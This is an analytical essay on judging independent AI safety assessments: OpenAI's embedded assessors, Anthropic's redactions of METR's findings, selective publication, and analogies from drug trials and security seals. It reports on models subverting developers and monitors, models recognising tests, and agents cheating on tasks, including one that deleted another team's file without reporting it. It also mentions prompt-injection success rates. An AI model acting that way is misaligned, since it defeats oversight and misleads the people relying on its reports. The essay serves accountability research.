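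### Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire

OpenAI announced all four of its embedded assessors on November 16. The assessors' published plans differ mainly in how easily a reader could later check whether the assessor followed them.

Apollo Research, a commercial assessor, is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants to know whether models try to subvert their developers, for example by undermining the systems meant to monitor them. It had said what it would look for well before the announcement. On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently:

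- training gave the model no incentive for subversion
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it

The pilot covers the same four subjects, but two of the claims became easier to support. In OpenAI's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, one claim is about whether strong tests "elicit subversion". A model could have the tendency without showing it in a test, particularly if it recognised the test. The last claim changed from saying that reasoning "would be detected" to saying that it "would be detectable". Detectable reasoning might still go undetected, for example in a log that nobody reads. OpenAI also says Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, so the change may be accidental. Readers of Apollo's final report should check which version of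 the claim it addresses.

Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful but might be hard to enforce, because evidence of a serious flaw in an unreleased model is usually confidential as well as unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

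Conversations with OpenAI's staff come with tighter conditions. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI against publication of a junior employee's mistake, but it gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance, and that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably be put off.

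The nonprofit METR has a more precisely defined subject. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for some of its outputs. METR will have saved copies of the model from different points in the run, records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. The simple rule of choosing the largest run leaves OpenAI little room to pick one with unusually little misaligned behaviour, and readers will notice if METR's report covers something smaller. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR tested in a recent exercise.

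Goodfire, a commercial firm, will use its platform mainly to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish findings "as the collaboration progresses." This may be useful engineering, but the announced plan includes no claim to test and no commitment to a specific report. Goodfire could follow the plan and publish only three encouraging results. A regulator should therefore give little weight to Goodfire's choice of what to publish, even if each result is correct.

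### Critics of the pilots and the dispute over Apollo's access

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who help an assessor find its blind spots, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

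OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides could be right, because access to raw reasoning and unreleased models is deeper than most outside assessors have had but still well short of what Altman promised. The shortfall matters to a reader of the eventual reports when it affects a particular claim. Without access to Slack, an assessor can still examine training records, but it would have more trouble showing that nobody inside OpenAI had noticed a model misbehaving.

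By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that discussions were continuing and that Apollo was trying to influence them. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the planned claims.

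The published plan favours Apollo's side of the argument but can't fully settle it. OpenAI had said Apollo would initially get "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). The plural "models" is hard to reconcile with part of one model's training. But "selected" lets OpenAI decide how many models to share and which ones, and OpenAI didn't say when each stage of access would begin. If it had named the models and training stages, as it named the run that METR would study, there would be much less to argue about.

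Apollo has its own interest in the outcome, since it publicly argues for embedded assessment and provides it. Apollo had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on September 30 that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access. Before the dispute, it had also said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That statement is fairly good evidence of Apollo's honesty, because a commercial firm takes a risk by criticizing its arrangement with a developer whose permission it needs, and a firm that meant to produce a flattering report would have little reason to do so. The statement also means that, by Apollo's own account, a reassuring conclusion from the pilot would deserve less weight.

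### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's work at Anthropic shows how such restrictions can affect a finished report. Bot Mutiny recounts that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. This work led to its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could state its main conclusions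 about risk freely.

Readers can still check part of the argument. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration fairly well, but a doubling less firmly.

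For the rest, readers depend on METR's judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. The redactions may also bias the public evidence. If Anthropic had discovered a very effective way to speed up its research, that information could help a competitor, and it would also be strong evidence of acceleration. Redacting it could make the public evidence understate the case. Nobody outside can tell whether this happened, but readers at least know from METR's notice that most of the best evidence is missing.

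METR's access also let it compare a public document with a private one. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

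The same assessor can work under very different terms for the same developer. These are three of METR's publications on Anthropic from autumn 2026.

| Publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Mainly scores, answers and an interview supplied by Anthropic, plus a few tests over ten working days | Review and edit |
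| Review of misalignment risks, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Over eleven weeks inside the company | Redact non-public information |

Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary for Mythos 5.1, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

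Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, over which its powers were narrower. This is probably because METR had seen far more secrets by November. An assessor with shallow access can truthfully advertise a report with no redactions because it never saw anything worth hiding, so readers should check what an assessor had access to before they judge its report by the redactions.

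Another reason a veto is worse than a redaction right is that readers may never learn a vetoed report existed, and they will see only reports the client could tolerate. Under a redaction right like Anthropic's in November, the conclusions appeared and readers knew something was missing.

Small redactions needn't cause much concern if the assessor describes them. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what METR had left out of its report, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. He said none of it had affected the conclusions. Readers can hold METR to that statement, and a regulator with access to the unredacted report could check it.

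### Comparing the plan with the report

Someone with the plan and the report side by side can do most of this comparison without technical training, often in less than a day.

1. Confirm that the plan came first. Find its publication date and the date of the first test, and keep your own copy, since web pages change.
2. Check that the report covers the version named in the plan, with the same tools and filters.
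3. Go through the plan's tests one by one and mark each as reported, changed or missing. Then mark any test that appears only in the report.
4. Compare the thresholds and the number of attempts. If the plan gave no threshold, treat "passed" as the assessor's opinion and look at the score.
5. List what the assessor asked to see, what the developer provided and what it removed from the report.
6. For every difference, look for a reason, the date of the decision and who asked for it. A change made before anyone saw results is much less worrying than the same change made afterwards.
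7. Rewrite the main conclusion so that it covers only what the assessor tested, and decide on that basis.

Apollo's forthcoming reports will be a good chance to apply the last step. Suppose its training report finds no incentive for subversion but covers only part of one model's training. That would support only the conclusion that Apollo found no such incentive in that part. A regulator would learn very little from it about OpenAI's other models, even if Apollo did excellent work.

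Plans can change for good reasons, such as when a developer replaces a model halfway through or an early test turns out to be broken. METR showed how to handle this in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed (METR, 2026). In the original, METR found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, partly because of later evidence, that the risk was very low. If METR had published only the updated review, readers couldn't have seen what it thought before Anthropic responded.

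Readers can spot some warning signs before they start the comparison. An undated plan is worth no more than a caveat in the report, because the assessor could have written it after seeing the results. Readers should also be wary of limits that would fit any result, such as "no test can rule out every risk", which is as true of a superb assessment as of a useless one. A limit such as "We will not test the agent with internet access" is more useful, because a buyer can see which conclusion to avoid.

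Unexplained changes between the plan and the report are the most serious warning sign. If a plan promised results in four categories and the report gives three, a sceptical reader should assume the fourth went badly and ask the assessor about it. The assessor may answer that the developer had the score removed. That would clear the assessor of hiding it, but the reader still shouldn't count the category as a pass.

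## Checking whether unfavourable results are published

Readers can compare an assessor's plan with its report only if the report is published. An assessor could follow its plan exactly, discover that a client's agent deletes files it shouldn't touch, and publish nothing. Visitors to its website would find only the clients whose systems passed.

Assessors sometimes answer this worry by pointing to bad results they did publish. How reassuring that is depends on the kind of results and how many others the firm withheld.

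### What it costs to publish a bad result

An assessor that publishes the failure of a client's system may lose the client, and other developers will notice. Publication is therefore decent evidence that the assessor can resist a client's pressure, but weaker evidence of skill, since the fault may have been obvious.

A test can also be inconclusive. If an assessor tries 30 attacks on a system and none works, this looks like a pass, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be nearly 10%. The developer may also withdraw access halfway through a test. Publishing an inconclusive result is embarrassing, because the client paid for an answer, but it rarely makes anyone angry. The assessor may be tempted to report a pass instead, and few outsiders would notice. If an assessor regularly reports inconclusive tests, readers have some reason to think that its passes are based on more than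 a lack of evidence.

The most expensive admission is usually that the assessor's own method was wrong. Imagine that its automatic grader counted any answer that began with an apology as a refusal, even if instructions for making a weapon followed. Every earlier report that relied on the grader would be in doubt, and the firm would have to tell clients whose systems had passed. Firms often find such errors only by looking for them, so publishing one is some evidence of competence as well as honesty. (A firm that has to publish one every month probably just has poor methods.)

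An assessor can also measure its method's errors before anyone complains. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, used a language model to search its test records for cheating by AI models. The institute then checked this monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor may still miss some, so readers should treat the published cheating rates as lower bounds. A commercial assessor could run the same kind of check fairly cheaply and tell readers which way its figures are likely to be wrong.

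### Why readers need the total

Suppose an assessor tests 40 systems and finds serious faults in 20 of them. It publishes 18 of the 20 favourable reports and 2 of the 20 unfavourable ones. Readers see 20 reports, two of them unfavourable, and conclude that about 10% of the systems it tests have serious faults, when the true figure is 50%. Every published report may be accurate, and the firm can truthfully advertise that it publishes failures.

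If the firm also published the total of 40, readers would know that 20 reports were missing. They could work out that between 2 and 22 systems, or 5% to 55%, had failed. That range is wide, but it is less misleading than the 10% they would calculate from the published reports alone. If the firm gave the number of failures too, readers would have the true rate without learning any client's name.

What a reader can infer from the two published failures also depends on how many faults the firm found in total. Suppose a reliable assessor publishes each bad result with a probability of 80% and an unreliable one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If a firm found only two faults and published both, the likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.01, or 64, which is strong evidence that it is reliable. If it found 20 faults, the same two reports are strong evidence that it is unreliable, because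 a reliable firm would almost certainly have published more. A reader who knows only that a firm has published at least one failure learns very little. Among firms that found 20 faults, 88% of the unreliable ones and nearly all of the reliable ones would have published at least one, so the ratio is only about 1.1.

Selective publication hides how strict an assessor is, even though it doesn't make any particular pass false. A firm that fails half its clients' systems can look just like one that fails a tenth of them. The harm is greater when the missing report is about the system a buyer is considering, because the pass may have come from a second or third attempt.

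A firm could lower its reported total of jobs by relabelling those that go badly as "preliminary scans", or by ending them before it reaches a conclusion. The count should therefore start from signed contracts and include work that stopped early. An accountant could check the list against the firm's invoices without reading any findings. Confidentiality is a weak objection to publishing a total, though a firm with three clients that reports one failure has nearly identified the client concerned. Such a firm could combine several years or give the details only to a regulator.

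Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the nonprofit had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. That one-line total is useful because a single invoice could prove it wrong.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and developers find it much harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Publishing evidence helps readers judge the reports that are released, but they still need to know the total number of reports to tell whether any were withheld.

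### Antidepressant trials

Outsiders can rarely compare published results with a complete list of the studies that were run. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials, including those that had unfavourable results.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. For each trial, they took the FDA's judgement of whether the drug had worked on the main planned outcome, then searched for a matching journal article.

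The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 did not appear, 11 appeared in a form that made the results look positive, and three appeared as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

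If the 22 trials had still been missing but the journals had described all the others as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 articles (73%) would have been positive. So missing trials account for roughly half of the distortion, and favourable rewriting for the rest. A regulator who only counts an AI assessor's reports will notice missing ones but not rewritten ones, because finding those requires comparing the reports with the plans.

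The follow-up by Turner and colleagues (2022) covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, journals published seven with their real results and two as positive, and six were not published. About 71% of the published articles (17 of 24) therefore presented the drugs' results as positive, although the FDA judged only 50% of the trials positive.

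That is a clear improvement. In the years between, Congress passed a law requiring companies to post results and journals began to insist on registration, though the comparison can't show whether either change, or something else, was responsible. Even in this closely regulated industry, where the government holds the kind of full list that nobody has for AI assessments, more than half of the unfavourable results were still missing or disguised.

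### What happened when posting became compulsory

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. The public can then see the results even if no journal publishes them.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and at all for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, perhaps because large companies have staff whose job is to report results. Compliance hadn't improved since the middle of 2018.

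Results from publicly funded trials were also often missing or late. In August 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Twenty-five had no results posted, and another 12 had posted them late.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. The notice went to Acceleron Pharma, which then submitted the missing results. By early 2025 the FDA had sent only a handful of such notices and fined nobody.

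Still, outsiders can use the registry to see who is late. DeVito's team could calculate a compliance rate because each trial had an entry with a completion date, whether or not its results were reported. A rule that AI assessors must publish their reports would need a similar list of assessments that had started. Without one, nobody could tell how many reports were missing.

### New York City's missing audits

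New York City has no list of the employers that must get a yearly bias audit under its hiring law, which it began enforcing in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must by law give applicants.

The 373 employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might believe its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright's team called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

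Employers also have an incentive not to post unfavourable results. The law doesn't require them to stop using a tool that selects women or minorities less often, but a posted summary could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer whose audit found a low ratio might well choose to risk a fine, which is at most $500 for a first violation. We therefore can't infer from the 18 posted audits how biased hiring tools in the city usually are, because employers with good results had more reason to post.

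A later audit by New York State's comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests that the city didn't look hard for violations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had mainly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. When it reviewed the websites of 32 companies, it found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

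This comparison is more informative than the original count of 18 because two teams examined the same companies. A regulator that reports few violations may be bad at finding them, and the same is true of an assessor that reports few flaws.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

An assessor doesn't need to bury a report to produce a selective record. It can let developers decide which results count.

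Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking based on users' votes, let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. A developer could see each variant's score and release only the best one, and the public never saw the other scores.

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody cheats. If 27 variants are equally good and each score is typically off by 10 points through luck, the best will look about 20 points better than it is. When Singh's team submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, the scores came out 17 points apart.

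LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading analysis. It said that any developer could submit models, and that the ranking wasn't unfair to the others just because one company chose to submit more. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because the public couldn't try them. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the dispute too.

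LMArena has a point about luck. A developer's variants differ, so choosing among them can produce a better model, and new votes after release gradually correct a lucky score. But that doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, because a reader who sees a high score can't tell whether the developer tried one variant or 27. LMArena could fix this by printing the number of variants next to each score, without revealing how the unreleased ones did.

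Readers can seldom check a published score against a second one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so an unfavourable score that a party withholds will usually stay unknown. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

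### When a finding against the payer deserves extra weight

An assessor that criticises the company paying it can deserve the special credit people often give it, depending on why the assessor's other results are biased.

The table extends the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. The error rates are again invented.

| Assessor | Flawed systems it fails | Sound systems it fails | Chance of a flaw after a fail | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
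|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and neutral | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 82% | 2.6% |
| Lenient towards the developer | 60 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 88% | 15% |
| Careless | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 60% | 16% |
| Profits from alarm | 190 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 44% | 1.8% |

The lenient assessor fails a system only when the evidence is overwhelming, so its rare failing verdicts deserve slightly more weight than the neutral assessor's. The careless assessor misses just as many flaws, but its failing verdicts deserve less weight because many are mistaken. A reader who knows only that a firm rarely fails anyone can't tell whether it is lenient or careless.

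An assessor that profits from alarm, such as a firm that sells protection, has the opposite bias to a lenient one, so a pass is the result that goes against its interest. It fails so many sound systems that most of its fail verdicts are wrong, but a system it passes is probably fine.

Publishing a failure also has to hurt the client before it shows that an assessor will act against the client's interest. Some clients pay assessors to find failures. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* describes Irregular, a startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired to find out how people might misuse their models. A developer that hires such a firm before release presumably wants it to find flaws in time to fix them. If the firm later publishes a flaw that the developer has already fixed, both companies look good. Publishing a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed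 and didn't want to discuss would be a much better sign of independence.

Even a frightening result can make a developer look good. When a report finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking, customers also learn that the model is very capable.

Nonprofit assessors also have funders. Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. A harsh finding about Anthropic might therefore put more of Transluce's income at risk than one about OpenAI, so it might deserve a little more credit.

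### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of leading AI models and naming the poor performers. Few commercial assessors have done anything so public.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The test ran each model repeatedly on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, and Claude's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but luck can't explain the gap between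 them and the worst.

Some of the companies Gray Swan named are its clients. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and says it has more than 20 customers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on the cheating test. The two worst models came from Google and SpaceXAI. The announcement doesn't name either company, although its headline would surely include Google. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also sponsored one of Gray Swan's contests together, according to its *Latest News*.

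So publishing the two worst cheating scores wasn't clearly against Gray Swan's interest. That doesn't mean the scores are biased, because developers that pay for outside testing may care more about cheating, or may have used Gray Swan's earlier findings to reduce it. The results also don't always favour its named clients. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Google's best model.

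Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, are more persuasive. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, the worst result of any model. Google's models did best, with rates as low as 2.3%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the launch. Gray Swan published Nvidia's poor result even though the two companies are working together on 12 new benchmarks, which is some evidence of its independence.

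But Gray Swan also gains from that result. It sells Cygnal, a product that blocks dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and Link's announcement warns customers that every AI deployment is "an open attack surface until proven otherwise." The day after the launch, the tracker's changelog listed prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", apparently a version of the same model with Gray Swan's own protection. If that version did far better, the test would also advertise the protection. The 94.3% figure could still be correct, but a buyer should want someone other than Gray Swan to repeat both tests before paying for the protection.

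Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI, the developer that came first. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt the release of an OpenAI model it considers unsafe (Fortune, 2025). A poor score for GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised questions about his committee. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Readers should check the policy for rules on Kolter's part in scoring OpenAI's models.

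Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* rightly promises to "publish every result", and readers can partly check whether it does. The site has reports on 78 models, but gives chemical and biological misuse scores for only 54 and cheating scores for only 20. Gray Swan may not have run the other tests yet, or older models may not work as agents. For its November contest, the site counts 26 tested models but ranks only 24. That gap may also have an innocent explanation, but it is worth asking about.

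The promise also covers only the public tests. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers too, so its public record could be complete while every bad result from the private work stayed confidential. Gray Swan could answer most of these questions by publishing one table that marks each combination of model and benchmark as published, withheld or not yet run, and shows which developers paid it in the past year. For the private work, a yearly count of assessments and serious failures would be enough to start with.

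## Checking certificates and public rankings: evidence from the security market

Long before Gray Swan began ranking AI models, other firms were certifying and testing security products for buyers who couldn't judge quality themselves. A shop owner can't tell which antivirus program would stop next month's attack, and a shopper can't see what a website does with her email address. These seals and tests have a mostly discouraging record, but it is detailed enough to show what went wrong.

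### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Microsoft and eBay used it. Site owners paid up to $7,999 a year and mostly assessed their own sites.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether the seal went to trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, and disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check for spyware. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed such tests. Among about half a million popular sites, he compared those with the seal to those without it, and did the same for a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

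| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Here, unusually, we can calculate a likelihood ratio from real data. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so the ratio is about 0.45. A shopper who saw the seal should have cut her odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. Because most sites were trustworthy, the probability would have fallen only from 97.5% to 94.6%, but a seal should raise it.

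Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people the seller least wants. Bad drivers, for example, want more car insurance than good drivers do. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it, while a site that plans to send its visitors a lot of junk mail gains more. TRUSTe's light checks did little to keep such sites out. Edelman found that giving an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah, led to 485 messages a week.

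Certified sites also tended to be more complicated, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or forbid spyware in downloads, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. That would make the seal accurate on its own terms, but of little use to shoppers, who seem to have read it as a general sign of good behaviour.

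TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings after an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact refutes the findings. If TRUSTe turned down 12% of applicants for reasons unrelated to how they treated visitors, the remaining 88% would be no safer than applicants as a whole. The required changes might also have been small edits to privacy policies.

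TRUSTe's conduct after issuing a seal is more revealing. Edelman reports that it revoked two certifications in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members, and did not conclude that any complaint required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine investigated applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman credits this for its better result, but the evidence is weak. If BBBOnLine's 287 sites had been no better than average, we would expect about seven to be untrustworthy, with roughly a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. Among sites with forms or downloads, the BBBOnLine seal was associated with less trustworthiness, though this could also be chance. The study is much stronger evidence that TRUSTe's seal was misleading than that BBBOnLine's was useful.

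BBBOnLine, the stricter scheme, also stayed small. It had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had far more members and showed no sign of disappearing, even though shoppers who understood the figures would have ignored its seal. Edelman suggests that people learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies, and later members benefited from their reputation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. This comparison assumes that the early members hadn't changed their behaviour in the meantime. So a buyer may learn little from the famous names on a new AI certificate's website about the companies that get certified three years later.

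### The annual reviews that didn't happen

TRUSTe told visitors to its website that it recertified every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit after becoming a for-profit company.

SecurityWeek reported that TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed to keep detailed records of its children's privacy work for ten years. The FTC (2015) approved a final order the following March that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved customers with multi-year contracts and made up only 10% of the total for the period.

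Babel's figure may well be right, but a shopper could not tell whether a site was in that 10%, because the seal looked the same either way. Printing the date of the last review beside each seal would have exposed the problem within a year. The settlement came to less than $200 for each missed review, a small fraction of the highest annual fee.

### NSS Labs against CrowdStrike

A certifier needs vendors to apply, but a firm that publishes comparative tests can buy a product and test it without the vendor's permission. NSS Labs, an American testing company, did this with a product from the security firm CrowdStrike, and the resulting dispute lasted more than two years.

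CrowdStrike hired NSS in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, then ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. It complained, for example, that they treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS got Falcon through a reseller and kept testing. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a court to block the report. The court refused, and NSS published a poor grade for Falcon. In May 2019 the companies settled on confidential terms, and NSS apologised and retracted the grade. NSS admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it hadn't properly switched on Falcon's prevention features, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

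If NSS tested CrowdStrike's product with its protection partly off, the grade was worthless and CrowdStrike was right to object. But an assessor deserves more credit for volunteering such an error than for admitting it to end a lawsuit, and because the settlement terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell how freely NSS chose its words.

Meanwhile, in September 2018, NSS filed a lawsuit of its own. It accused CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of vendors and testers, of conspiring to keep it from testing the vendors' products. NSS said vendors' licences stopped it from legally buying products for public tests. It also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test, which NSS compared to handing out the answers before an exam.

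A judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, says the court also considered the standard voluntary and didn't regard the vendors' majority in AMTSO as coercion. NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case in December, so no court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott. NSS Labs (2019) still maintained that it had found evidence of a conspiracy when it sued, while an AMTSO board member called the case "disruptive, expensive, and without merit."

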